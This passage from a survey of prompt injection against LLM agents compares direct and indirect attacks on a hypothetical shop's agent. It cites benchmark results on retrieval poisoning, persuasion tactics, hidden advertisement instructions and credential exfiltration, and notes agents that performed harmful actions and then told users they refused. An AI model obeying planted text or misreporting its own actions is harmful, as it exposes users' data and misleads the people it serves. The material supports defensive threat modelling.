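The first row shows that retrieval alone achieves almost nothing. In the second row, more than half of the planted texts were never retrieved, but those that were retrieved were often enough for the attack to succeed. On another set of questions, passages supporting the wrong answer met both conditions on their own: 99% were retrieved, and the attack success rate was 100%.

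The 97% figure comes from a setup that favours the attacker. There were five planted texts for five places, so a retrieval rate of 96% means that an average of 4.8 of the 5 texts the model read came from the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which proposes a rival attack, argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the documents retrieved. A seller with one kettle page would rarely achieve that, but someone with fifty fake reviewer accounts might.

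The texts planted in PoisonedRAG contained false facts rather than commands. When Zou and colleagues instead planted an instruction to give the wrong answer, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. A false claim in a product description, such as that a kettle works on induction hobs, can mislead customers even though it contains no instruction for a detector to find.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single planted text could get retrieved from a realistic collection. They criticise earlier experiments for skipping this step, for example by putting the attack in the latest email and having the user ask about the latest email. They planted one text per query in 11 standard document collections, with 100 queries each. An ordinary malicious text never reached the top five results. When they added a short opening, tuned automatically to resemble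 the query, the text reached the top five almost every time in seven collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the harder ones. The tuning cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per query for commercial embedding models. In more than 80% of trials with one poisoned email, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ran code that sent out secret keys.

The attack succeeded less often when the genuine documents matched the query more closely, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On one large collection, the fifth-best genuine text's similarity to the query averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The shop can therefore make the attack somewhat harder by writing good articles on the questions customers often ask.

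Chang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the query and could send texts to the same embedding model. Openings tuned on one small open-weight model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model. The seller also has to guess how customers will phrase their questions. An attacker can cover many guesses at once, as McHugh notes of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that covered many topics in one long email.

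### Why the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

The usual protection against SQL injection is a parameterised query. If the shop looks up orders by surname, the programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a blank for the name. The database parses the command before it fills in the blank, so if a customer types SQL as her surname, the database searches for orders with that text as the surname.

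A language model has no such blank. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, NCSC, December 2025), quoted earlier, explains that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Its example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text asking for approval. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but the model predicts its next words from the whole text, including the hidden request. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), ordinary injection exploits a program that fails to separate code from data, whereas nobody has defined such a separation in a skill file.

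The comparison with SQL injection is also misleading about testing. SQL injection is deterministic, as Brodt and colleagues note, so an attack that works once works every time. A model's response varies, and an attack with a 1% chance of success has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The shop could run 100 tests without a successful attack and still lose addresses the next day. The possible damage also differs, because SQL injection mostly affects the database, while prompt injection can use any permissions and tools the application has.

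McHugh still finds the comparison useful for describing an attack, but says it is a poor guide to preventing one. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises developers to limit what the system can do. One rule he passes on is that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading the kettle description, the shop's agent could do only what the seller could do, which does not include emailing customers. This would reduce the third factor sharply, but if reading one seller's page were enough to block a refund, an honest customer who asked about a hob and a cracked kettle in the same chat would have to start again.

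### Markers, roles and training

Developers use the scaffolding to put markers around each stretch of text, showing whether it comes from the system prompt, the user, the model's own earlier output or a tool. Unlike a placeholder in a database query, a marker is more input, so it works only if training has taught the model to treat the text inside it differently.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role markers determine how a model represents text. They put identical passages of web text inside each of five kinds of marker and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the markers determined the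 representation, the probe should have classified these messages as tool output. In four open-weight models, it still gave the user's role an average probability of 76% to 88%. The probe generally classified text that sounded like a user's as the user's, even when it was labelled as tool output.

They next tried 1,000 times to make an agent upload a secret file while it was summarising a web page, presenting the same command in 212 different ways. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the command scored as least like user text on the probe, and in 70% where it scored as most like user text. This is good evidence that confusion about the source contributes to prompt injection, but it doesn't show how much, because a presentation that makes text look more like the user's may also persuade the model in other ways. The models were of moderate size, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and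 larger ones may distinguish between sources better.

Since 2024, researchers have tried training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool outputs. Such a model should treat a command in the kettle description as information about the page. Training against injection reduces the second factor. Nguyen and colleagues compared two of Meta's Llama models with their Meta-SecAlign versions, which are trained to resist planted instructions, on the same 400 combinations of task and attack. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% in the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% in the larger one.

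Ye and colleagues doubt that such gains come from models recognising where text comes from. They cite earlier studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged, and one in which a model trained to separate roles had learned to rely on the position of the text instead. They think models mostly memorise what attacks look like, so a new kind of attack succeeds. The INFUSE results cannot show whether they are right, because its 56 attacks are fixed texts that the researchers did not rewrite to beat the trained models. The Anthropic finding about pasted text fits the memorisation view, since a model that had learned which sources to obey should not become easier to fool when the same kind of instruction arrives through a different channel. But pasted text is a hard case, because it is inside the user's message.

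### Does an agent trust the output of its own commands?

Somebody else may have written the words in a program's output, so an agent would be wrong to trust that output more than a file it found just because it ran the program itself. *Authority Is Not a String* gives the examples of a tampered test program and a script downloaded from the network, either of which can put an attacker's text into a coding agent's command output. In the shop, the agent requests an order lookup, which returns the delivery note that a customer typed.

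INFUSE is designed to address this question. It separates static surfaces, such as files and configuration settings prepared before the run, from dynamic ones, such as program output, logs and error messages that appear while the agent works. Its software sorts everything the agent reads into 12 types, so that researchers can compare attack success between them. The published results break success down by model, task and type of harm, but they do not give separate rates for files and command output, so they do not yet answer the question.

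Two of its example runs had opposite outcomes. In one, GPT-4o-mini encountered a fake audit requirement in the output of its first command, read some cloud credentials and copied them into a project file. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a planted request in a file, identified it as an attempt at manipulation and carried on with its work. The model, task and attack all differed, so we can't tell from these two runs whether files or command output are more dangerous.

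INFUSE's main set-up would also make any difference hard to interpret. Its agents have a single tool, which runs one command per turn, so they read a file by running a command that prints it, and both kinds of text reach the model as command output. Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have separate tools for reading files and running commands, and may behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in those two products, and only 102 succeeded again. The shop can label each part of an order record by who wrote it, whichever tool returned it, without waiting for a better experiment.

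## Is indirect injection more damaging than a direct attack?

A seller who plants text in a product description and a customer who types an attack into the chat may want the same thing, such as another customer's address. To decide which attack deserves more attention, the shop needs to know how often each one succeeds and how much harm it does when it succeeds. Researchers have measured success rates many times, with contradictory results. The claim that indirect injection does more harm rests mostly on arguments that hold only for some agents.

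### A competition in which indirect attacks did better

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition to get AI agents to break their rules, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The table shows the share of sessions that ended in a successful attack.

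| What the attacker wanted from the agent | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Pursuit of a forbidden objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Prohibited actions are the category closest to the wrong refund the shop fears, and indirect attacks in that category succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones. Indirect attacks also did better in every other category with figures for both methods, so the gap isn't due to attackers using the two methods for different categories of goal. These rates are per session, and one session could contain many attempts. The overall rate would be about 3.4% per attempt, rather than the 12.7% the paper reports per session.

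A low attack success rate protects the shop less than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If sessions were independent, a direct attacker with a 5.7% chance of success per session would need 40 sessions for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. An indirect attacker with a 27.1% chance would need eight.

The competition was not a controlled comparison, however, because participants chose which scenarios to attack and how. Some of the prize money rewarded speed and the number of successes, which gave participants good reason to choose easier scenarios and methods. The two methods may also have attracted people of different skill.

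The tasks also differed. In one direct scenario, a user tried to get another patient's records from a medical assistant whose system prompt forbade looking up anyone else. In one indirect scenario, a planted event listing had to make a calendar assistant delete all the user's events for 2025. The assistant was allowed to delete events at the user's explicit request, so the attack only had to make it mistake the listing's instructions for the user's. Other indirect scenarios were stricter. In one, a hiring assistant was instructed to give the lowest score to any CV that contained instructions to score it highly.

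In both of these indirect scenarios, the organisers inserted the attacker's text into a prepared tool result, so the agent always read it. A real seller has to get his text retrieved first. If that happened in about 21% of the relevant conversations, an indirect success rate of 27.1% would fall to 5.7%, the same as the direct rate. Retrieval is almost certain when a customer asks about one particular kettle, so the advantage of indirect injection remains in that case, but the advantage could easily disappear for a review planted among thousands.

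Judging errors may also have affected the figures. One participant got credit for making an agent speak forbidden French by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. Another persuaded a pharmaceutical sales agent that its insulin was ten times stronger than usual, which made an illegal price look fair. This should not have counted, because an attack had to make the agent break the rule knowingly.

### Most agents in a later test were weaker against direct attacks

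Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, got the opposite result for most of the agents they tested. They simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal, in 14 domains such as finance, medicine and customer service. Their benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks, 1,998 indirect and 1,878 direct. After each run, a program inspects the simulated service to check whether the attacker reached the goal, such as getting a payment sent.

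The tests covered eight combinations of a model and an agent framework, the ready-made software that runs the model in a loop. The last column of the table is the direct rate minus the indirect rate.

| Framework and model | Indirect | Direct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | +11.0 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | +12.1 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | +18.0 |
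| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | +1.7 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | +11.2 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | +3.0 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | +17.9 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | −7.8 |

Seven of the eight agents were more vulnerable to direct attacks, while the only one that ran on Gemini was more vulnerable to indirect ones. The paper's text gives the gap for those seven as over 20%, but its table shows gaps of 1.7 to 18 points. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the agents trust the user's words more than text from elsewhere. Giving the user priority over retrieved content protects an agent somewhat against sellers, but not against a customer who abuses that priority.

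The gap between indirect and direct attacks also depends on the agent framework. With GPT-5.2, it was 12.1 points in the OpenAI framework and 3.0 in OpenClaw. Results also vary widely across the 14 domains. Claude Code's two overall rates are nearly equal, but indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones in customer relationship management (40.6% versus 16.7%) and less often in research tasks (0% versus 19.7%). In customer service, the domain nearest to the shop, Claude Code was slightly weaker against direct attacks (27.6% versus 23.4% for indirect), and the Gemini agent was far weaker against indirect ones (75.1% versus 40.3% for direct).

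This comparison was not controlled either, because a direct attacker in DTap types the request and may also plant content in tools, skills or the surrounding services, while an indirect attacker can only plant content. The direct attacker is like a customer who can use both the chat and her delivery note, and ought to do better than someone who can use only one of them.

The two sets of tasks also have different goals. An indirect attack has to divert an agent that is busy with an honest user's task, and those tasks generally needed more tool calls than the direct ones. Weak agents may simply have failed to finish them. GPT-OSS-120B, which has one of the largest gaps, completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks.

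All these rates are high partly because Chen, Liu and colleagues included only attacks that had already worked. An automated attacker revised each attack up to ten times until it succeeded against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and people then selected from the results. When the researchers gave the agents the malicious goals in plain words, almost all refused. The table therefore measures how well attacks that worked on one agent carry over to others. In the 2025 competition, models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so attacks tuned on an OpenAI model may make other OpenAI models look more vulnerable than attacks tuned on another developer's model would.

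### The seller's channel was the weakest

"Indirect" covers several of the shop's attacker profiles, and DTap's results by channel show that they should be treated separately. A seller or reviewer would use the environment channel, which covers emails, web pages and reviews, while someone in the courier's position would use the tool channel.

| Framework and model | User's prompt | Tool | Skill | Environment |
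|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 49.3% | 41.7% | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7% | 31.4% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 63.4% | 83.3% | 26.7% |

All three agents were least vulnerable to attacks through the environment, including the Gemini agent, which had the highest overall indirect rate of the eight. Attacks through the prompt succeeded 1.6 to 2.2 times as often. Attacks through a poisoned tool succeeded about as often as those through the prompt against Claude Code, somewhat less often against GPT-5.4 and more often against Gemini.

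The skill figures probably rest on few tasks, although they look alarming. Each corresponds to either 15 or 5 successes out of 18, and every other legible skill rate in the paper is a multiple of one eighteenth. Combining channels helped the attacker a little. For example, planted content together with a poisoned tool succeeded 53.5% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 41.7% for the tool alone.

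For the shop, this suggests that the seller would find an attack harder than the customer would, and that the courier deserves more suspicion than the shop would probably give a business partner. The evidence is moderate because the attacks had different goals in each channel.

### Customers who persuade rather than command

Newer models appear to resist almost all direct attacks but fail more often against indirect ones. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Astra* (ctsd, 2026), an article from a German consultancy, also reports 99.99% resistance to direct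 attacks for GPT-6 Astra, but an indirect failure rate of 8.5%, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI's direct-attack test for GPT-5.6 measures only whether a user can override instructions that rank above the user's own. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, generated the attacks, and OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6. The result is real progress against that kind of attack. But a dishonest customer doesn't have to override any instructions, because she can tell the agent a false story that makes the refund she wants appear to be within the rules.

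*TACT-BENCH* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested customers of this kind against a retail agent much like the shop's, with a written policy, a database and 33 tools. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and saw the agent's replies but not the policy, the system prompt or the tools. Each customer had a plausible story and wanted something the policy explicitly forbade, such as a refund on a gift card sent to an outside email address. When the agent refused, the customer changed tactics, for example by claiming another employee had already approved the request.

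The table compares three attackers. The improvising customer knows the goal and the facts but has no prepared strategy. The prepared customer has a story and a list of tactics. The third attacker, in the last column, is a prepared customer who first makes an unrelated, honest request.

| Model running the shop agent | Improvising customer | Prepared customer | Prepared, after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
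| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |

A failure in the table doesn't always mean that the attacker won. When the customer runs out of tactics, she asks for something the policy allows, and the agent also fails if it never completes that request. The rate of forbidden actions is therefore lower than the failure rate. Even if only one in ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures involved a forbidden action, the rate would be 3.6%, about 70 times its failure rate in OpenAI's direct test. The model almost never gives in to a command from the user, but it is apparently much easier to persuade.

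The effect of the honest request matters particularly to shops. In one example, a customer asks the agent to register somebody to collect an order, which is allowed, and then to reissue a gift-card balance to a new email address, which is not. The agent running Mistral Large 3 did both. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust built up by the first request, and they tested two other explanations. Conversations of similar length without an honest request failed less often (39.9% against 57.2%, averaged over two models). Repeating the full policy just before the attack made almost no difference. These checks make conversation length and a forgotten policy unlikely causes, but they don't establish that the model forms anything like trust.

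TACT-Bench treats the tools and database as trustworthy, so it cannot compare persuasion with planted text. A fair comparison would keep the scenario, goal and attacker's effort constant and change only the attacker's position. DoomArena, a testing framework that varies which part of the system is malicious, comes closer to that design. Until someone runs that comparison on current models, the shop should not assume that either kind of attack generally succeeds more often.

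### Whose authority the attacker gains

The strongest argument that indirect injection is more damaging is that it can let an attacker act with the user's authority. Chen, Liu and colleagues give an example in which an honest user asks an assistant to read recent emails and deal with a customer's request. One email, from an outside address, contains an invented exchange in which the user seems to have agreed to a $2,500 payout. The assistant can access the user's PayPal account, which the sender could not do directly.

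The argument becomes clearer in symbols. Let $A(x)$ be everything that person $x$ may do without the agent's help, and $G(u)$ everything that the agent is able to do while serving user $u$. An attacker $a$ who talks to the agent directly gains

$$G(a) \setminus A(a)$$

which means whatever the agent can do for him that he may not do himself. An attacker who hijacks the agent while it serves a victim $v$ gains

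$$G(v) \setminus A(a)$$

Suppose the agent has exactly its user's rights, so that $G(u) = A(u)$ for every user, as is roughly true of a personal email assistant. A direct attacker gains nothing, because he could already read and send his own email. Indirect injection is clearly more harmful here, because it gives the attacker access to the victim's mailbox.

If the agent uses one powerful account for everybody, $G$ is the same whoever is talking to it, so the two attackers gain exactly the same thing whatever the honest user's authority. A shop agent that can look up any order and refund any amount is an example. Mellafe Zuvic found that common toolkits don't check individual calls by default, which suggests that many agents work this way.

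Restricting an agent to the current user's rights therefore helps much more against direct attacks than against indirect ones. If the shop's software lets the agent look up only the logged-in customer's orders, a dishonest customer can no longer get other people's addresses. The seller still can, because whenever an honest customer asks about his kettle, the agent can look up her address. To stop him, the shop also has to control where the agent can send data.

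Authority covers actions as well as access to records. The agent must be able to issue refunds, and a customer may persuade it to refund her own order after the deadline. She owns the order, but the refund is outside $A(a)$ because the rules forbid it. $G(a)$ shrinks to $A(a)$ only if the software enforces both the refund rules and order ownership.

*AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a defence, lists three reasons why indirect injection can do more harm than a direct attack: an honest user can set it off, agents have powerful tools, and the attack is stealthy and can spread to many agents. The second reason applies equally to direct attacks, since file access and code execution are just as dangerous when the attacker is the user.

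### Attacking without an account

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that an indirect attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. This matters a great deal for an assistant that only a company's employees can use, because outsiders who cannot chat with it can still email its users.

The argument is weak for the shop, because anyone can become a customer, and becoming a seller is presumably harder. Accounts matter more after a failed attempt. A customer who needs 40 chats to get one illicit refund leaves 40 suspicious conversations under her own name, and the shop can close her account. The seller's failed attempts are spread across honest customers' conversations, so nobody who looks at a single account will see a pattern, even though all of those conversations contain the same product description.

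### One page, many victims

Brodt and colleagues observe that a single poisoned source can affect every user whose application retrieves it, with no extra effort from the attacker. In the earlier example, the attacker edited one kettle's description and stole 20 addresses over 1,000 conversations. The customer who attacks directly has to conduct each conversation herself or write a program to do it.

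Direct attacks can also spread, because people can share them. In the 2025 competition, some attack templates worked across many scenarios and models with only small changes. One succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. If a customer posts a message that gets refunds out of the shop's agent, a thousand other people can use it. But those people have to choose to cheat the shop, while the seller's attack affects customers who only ask about a kettle.

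Reach also has to be weighed against the size of each loss. The expected harm from an attack is

$$H = n \times p \times d$$

where $n$ is the number of conversations in which the attack gets a chance, $p$ the chance of success in each, and $d$ the average damage from a success. With invented figures, the shop's calculation might look like this.

| Attack | $n$ | $p$ | $d$ | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
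| Customer seeks a refund after the deadline | 10 | 6% | $50 | $30 |
| Seller's description collects customers' addresses | 1,000 | 2% | $40 | $800 |
| Customer seeks the records of all customers, and the agent can read them | 10 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| The same customer, when the agent can read only her own records | 10 | 0.5% | $0 | $0 |

The attack least likely to succeed does by far the most harm in the third row and none in the fourth. The seller's attack costs the shop $800 whether or not the shop limits the agent to the current customer's records. Indirect injection's wider reach makes it more damaging when each success does a similar amount of harm, but one direct attack on an agent with access to everything can do more harm than thousands of small thefts.

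### Who notices

A user who sees that something has gone wrong can cancel a payment or warn the shop. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) therefore divide successful indirect attacks into covert ones, which leave no trace in the agent's final reply, and overt ones, which are visible in the reply. The rates of the two types add up to the attack success rate. In the runs they examined, the agent returned to the user's task after carrying out the planted instruction in covert attacks, but stopped at the attack in overt ones.

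An agent can also mislead its user without any effort from the attacker. Chen, Liu and colleagues often saw agents in the OpenAI and Google frameworks perform a harmful action and then refuse to perform it. They suspect this happens because the agents send several tool calls at once, without a chance to consider the result of each. A user who reads the refusal would reasonably conclude that the action had not been performed.

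Hiding an attack probably makes it less likely to succeed. In the 2026 competition that required attacks to stay out of the agent's reply, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks in 2025. The models were also newer, so concealment may explain only part of the difference.

Direct attacks can also go unnoticed by their victims, which weakens the argument that indirect attacks are worse because they are invisible. In a direct attack on a shop's agent, the user is the attacker and won't complain. The victim is the shop or another customer, who isn't in the conversation and can't see the agent's replies. If the agent cancels a customer's order at a stranger's request, she finds out when the parcel doesn't arrive. Only indirect attacks have to get past an honest user who might notice something odd.

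The shop could find both kinds of attack in its own logs. A direct attack appears in the chat messages, but an indirect one is visible only if the shop also keeps the tool outputs. If it saved only the chat transcripts, it would see an honest question about a hob and a correct answer, but nothing to explain the email the agent sent in between.

### When the user is the greater danger

According to TechRepublic, OpenAI tested GPT-Red against Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. Under attack, Vendy cut its prices, put an item worth over $100 on sale for 50 cents and cancelled someone else's order. TechRepublic's account leaves open whether GPT-Red posed as a customer or planted text elsewhere. The difference hardly matters for this agent, because it can change prices and cancel anyone's order, which puts the same power within reach of everyone who talks to it.

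The other case is a user who wants to harm people outside the system. Here the agent's skill may matter more than its permissions, since the user may want help with something they couldn't do alone. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that AISI had both models attack a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished. Because of a set-up error, both models started further inside the network than AISI intended.

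This experiment measured what the models can do without testing whether they would do it for a malicious customer. Public versions have safeguards and monitoring. In DTap, agents almost always refused plainly stated malicious requests, but under prepared direct attacks even the most resistant agent complied in 26.9% of tasks. The agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, complied in 59.6%. An attacker who can run such a model has less need to deceive someone else's agent, so the extra harm from indirect injection depends on what that agent has that the attacker lacks, such as a better model or a trusted email address.

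### Which kind is worse for which agent

Indirect injection is a worse threat than a direct attack for an agent that acts with each user's own rights, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send data or money out. Users of an email assistant or a coding agent on their own computer, for example, have little reason to attack it, but outsiders have a lot to gain. The danger is greater when many people's agents read the same source or when actions take effect before anyone can review them.

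Direct attack is a worse threat than indirect injection when strangers can talk to an agent that has more authority than any of them, especially if one successful attack can expose everyone's records. It is also worse when the agent has to judge whether a user's story is true, because an attacker who can lie convincingly does not need to plant text. When a highly capable agent can act on outside systems, the user may be the main danger even if the agent has no access to anyone's records.

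The shop's agent currently belongs in the second group, since it can look up every order and decides refunds by itself. A dishonest customer is therefore the shop's most urgent problem. Software that checks whose order it is and whether the rules allow a refund would remove most of what she could gain. The seller and the courier would then become the greater threat, because they could still reach the data of every honest customer the agent serves.

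## What does a test miss when an attacker is left out?

The shop may well test its agent against dishonest customers first, because they can currently do the most damage. If it stops there, it could choose the wrong model. An agent can resist almost every customer who lies to it and still leak honest customers' addresses because of a sentence that a malicious seller put in a product description. That agent will pass a test that includes only dishonest customers.

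### Switching the malicious party

In *DoomArena*, Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a framework, developed mainly at the software company ServiceNow, that lets a tester choose which party is malicious. It runs on top of existing test environments and inserts attacks into them. The tester sets which component the attacker controls, which attack to use, and how to check whether it succeeded. Switching from a malicious customer to a malicious product catalogue requires changing only those settings.

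Boisvert and colleagues tried this on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers talk to service agents. A malicious user pressed an airline's agent for compensation or upgrades that he was not entitled to. A retail agent serving an honest user consulted a malicious catalogue designed to extract the user's name and ZIP code. These attackers closely resemble the shop's dishonest customer and dishonest seller. The researchers also ran a version in which both the user and the catalogue were malicious. The table shows the attack success rates without any defence, averaged over three runs of each task.

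| Model running the agent | Malicious user | Malicious catalogue | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 34.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.0% | 17.4% | 69.2% |

All three models date from 2024, and current ones would score differently, but the table still shows how leaving out an attacker can change a ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks about eleven times as safe as GPT-4o when only the user is malicious, but slightly less safe when only the catalogue is. GPT-4o mini did better than both against the malicious catalogue, but it completed only 19.7% of the ordinary retail tasks, so it may have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted.

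Which of the two larger models is safer depends on where the attacks come from. Suppose a share $c$ of all attacks comes through the catalogue and the rest come from users. The two models are equally safe when

$$2.7(1-c) + 39.1c = 29.3(1-c) + 34.8c$$

which gives $c = 26.6/30.9 \approx 0.86$. At that mix, about 34% of attacks succeed against either model. Claude is the safer choice if fewer than 86% of attacks come through the catalogue, provided that every success does the same harm. If a leaked address cost the shop three times as much as an undeserved refund, the models would tie at 67%.

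The 86% is uncertain because the gap between the models against the catalogue could easily be due to chance. The rates there correspond to 135 successes in 345 runs for Claude and 120 in 345 for GPT-4o. For the malicious user, they correspond to 4 in 150 for Claude and 44 in 150 for GPT-4o, a difference far too large to be chance. If the models were equally vulnerable to the catalogue, GPT-4o would never be the safer choice. If Claude were ten points more vulnerable to it, the models would tie at 73% instead of 86%.

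A more serious weakness is that Boisvert and colleagues changed more than the attacker. They tested the malicious user against an airline agent with 50 tasks and the malicious catalogue against a retail agent with 115. The attackers also had different goals, and the retail agent, unlike the airline agent, used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. One figure caption in the paper places both attacks in the airline setting, but the description of the experiments and the results tables put the catalogue attack in retail. The results therefore suggest the reversal but don't prove it, because we can't tell how much of Claude's jump from 2.7% to 39.1% came from moving the attacker. Testing the malicious user alone against the retail agent would have helped, but the results include no such test.

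*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) studies the same question with a cleaner design. It runs 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces and scores attacks through two surfaces by the same procedure, so neither the tasks nor the scoring can explain a change in the ranking.

### Two advertisements in one online shop

Boisvert and colleagues ran another experiment that avoids the problem of different settings. Agents did 192 shopping tasks on a copy of an online shop where the attacker had bought advertising space. The attacker could use a banner, a pop-up window or both, each containing hidden instructions for the agent to visit an address the attacker controlled. The user was honest throughout.

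| Model running the agent | Banner | Pop-up | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.6% | 42.7% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 71.3% | 86.5% |

A tester who used only pop-ups would conclude that Claude was much safer than GPT-4o, while one who used only banners would find almost no difference, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. The site and tasks were the same in both cases, but the two advertisements differed in both wording and position.

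The last column shows a danger that neither single test would reveal. If the banner and the pop-up worked independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeded against Claude would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.406)(1 - 0.427) \approx 0.66$$

The measured rate was 97.4%. Two notices with similar demands may have looked more believable than one, but the experiment doesn't show why. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 95%, close to the measured 92.2%, so the combination added nothing. A tester therefore can't predict the effect of a combined attack from the separate results, even for two models that respond similarly to one of the attacks.

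The combined rates for the retail agent are harder to interpret. If the two attacks on GPT-4o were independent, both would have succeeded 54% of the time. The measured rate was 70.8%, but it includes only runs in which the conditions for both attacks arose, which may favour the attackers. The data theft and the illicit refund succeeded together more often when the customer asked GPT-4o to cancel an order, and both failed more often when the customer asked to return a product. This suggests that the two attackers can help or hinder each other depending on the task.

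Leaving out an attacker can also make a defence look better than it is. Boisvert and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-4o read the conversation and abort the task if it saw an attack. This cut the malicious catalogue's success against GPT-4o from 34.8% to 8.7%, but the malicious user's only from 29.3% to 22.7%. If the shop had tested this defence only against sellers, it would have expected it to stop three quarters of attacks, when it stopped less than a quarter of those by customers. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main table appears to print GPT-4o mini's results in GPT-4o's rows for the defended catalogue and combined tests.)

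### What recent threat models rule out

Most researchers test fewer kinds of attacker than this. Seven papers from 2026 give a fair idea of which attackers they include. Two are benchmarks. *ClawSafety* (2026) tests agents that can read and change a user's files and emails, and *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measures leaked secrets and forbidden actions. Four are defences. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) alters a model's internal activity while it reads tool results, and *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model revise an agent's protections after each failure. *Agent-Sentry* restricts an agent to behaviour learned from past runs, and Gao and colleagues trace each tool call to the text behind it. In the seventh paper, Chen and colleagues built an attack that rewrites its planted text after every failed attempt.

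| Paper | Whom or what it trusts | What the attacker controls | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-Sentry* | User, system prompt, tool code, scaffolding | Content from outside sources | Attacks that change only the reply, jailbreaks, ambiguous requests, network tampering |
| *ClawSafety* | System prompt, model weights, the software that runs the agent | One channel: a skill, an email or a web page | Openly harmful user requests, several channels at once |
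| Russinovich | User, system prompt, tool descriptions | Tool results only | Cases where the user or system prompt told the agent to obey the text |
| Alpay and Alpay | User, system prompt | Retrieved content and tool outputs | Tampering with the model's weights or training data, access to the running program |
| Gao and colleagues | User, and the agent as "honest but vulnerable" | Everything an outside provider supplies, including tool descriptions | Direct changes to the user's request or the agent |
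| Ruan and colleagues | Model, scaffolding | One at a time: user's request, outside content, memory, skill | How the memory or skill was poisoned |
| Chen and colleagues | User | One data source | Direct injection, compromised infrastructure, access to the model's internals |

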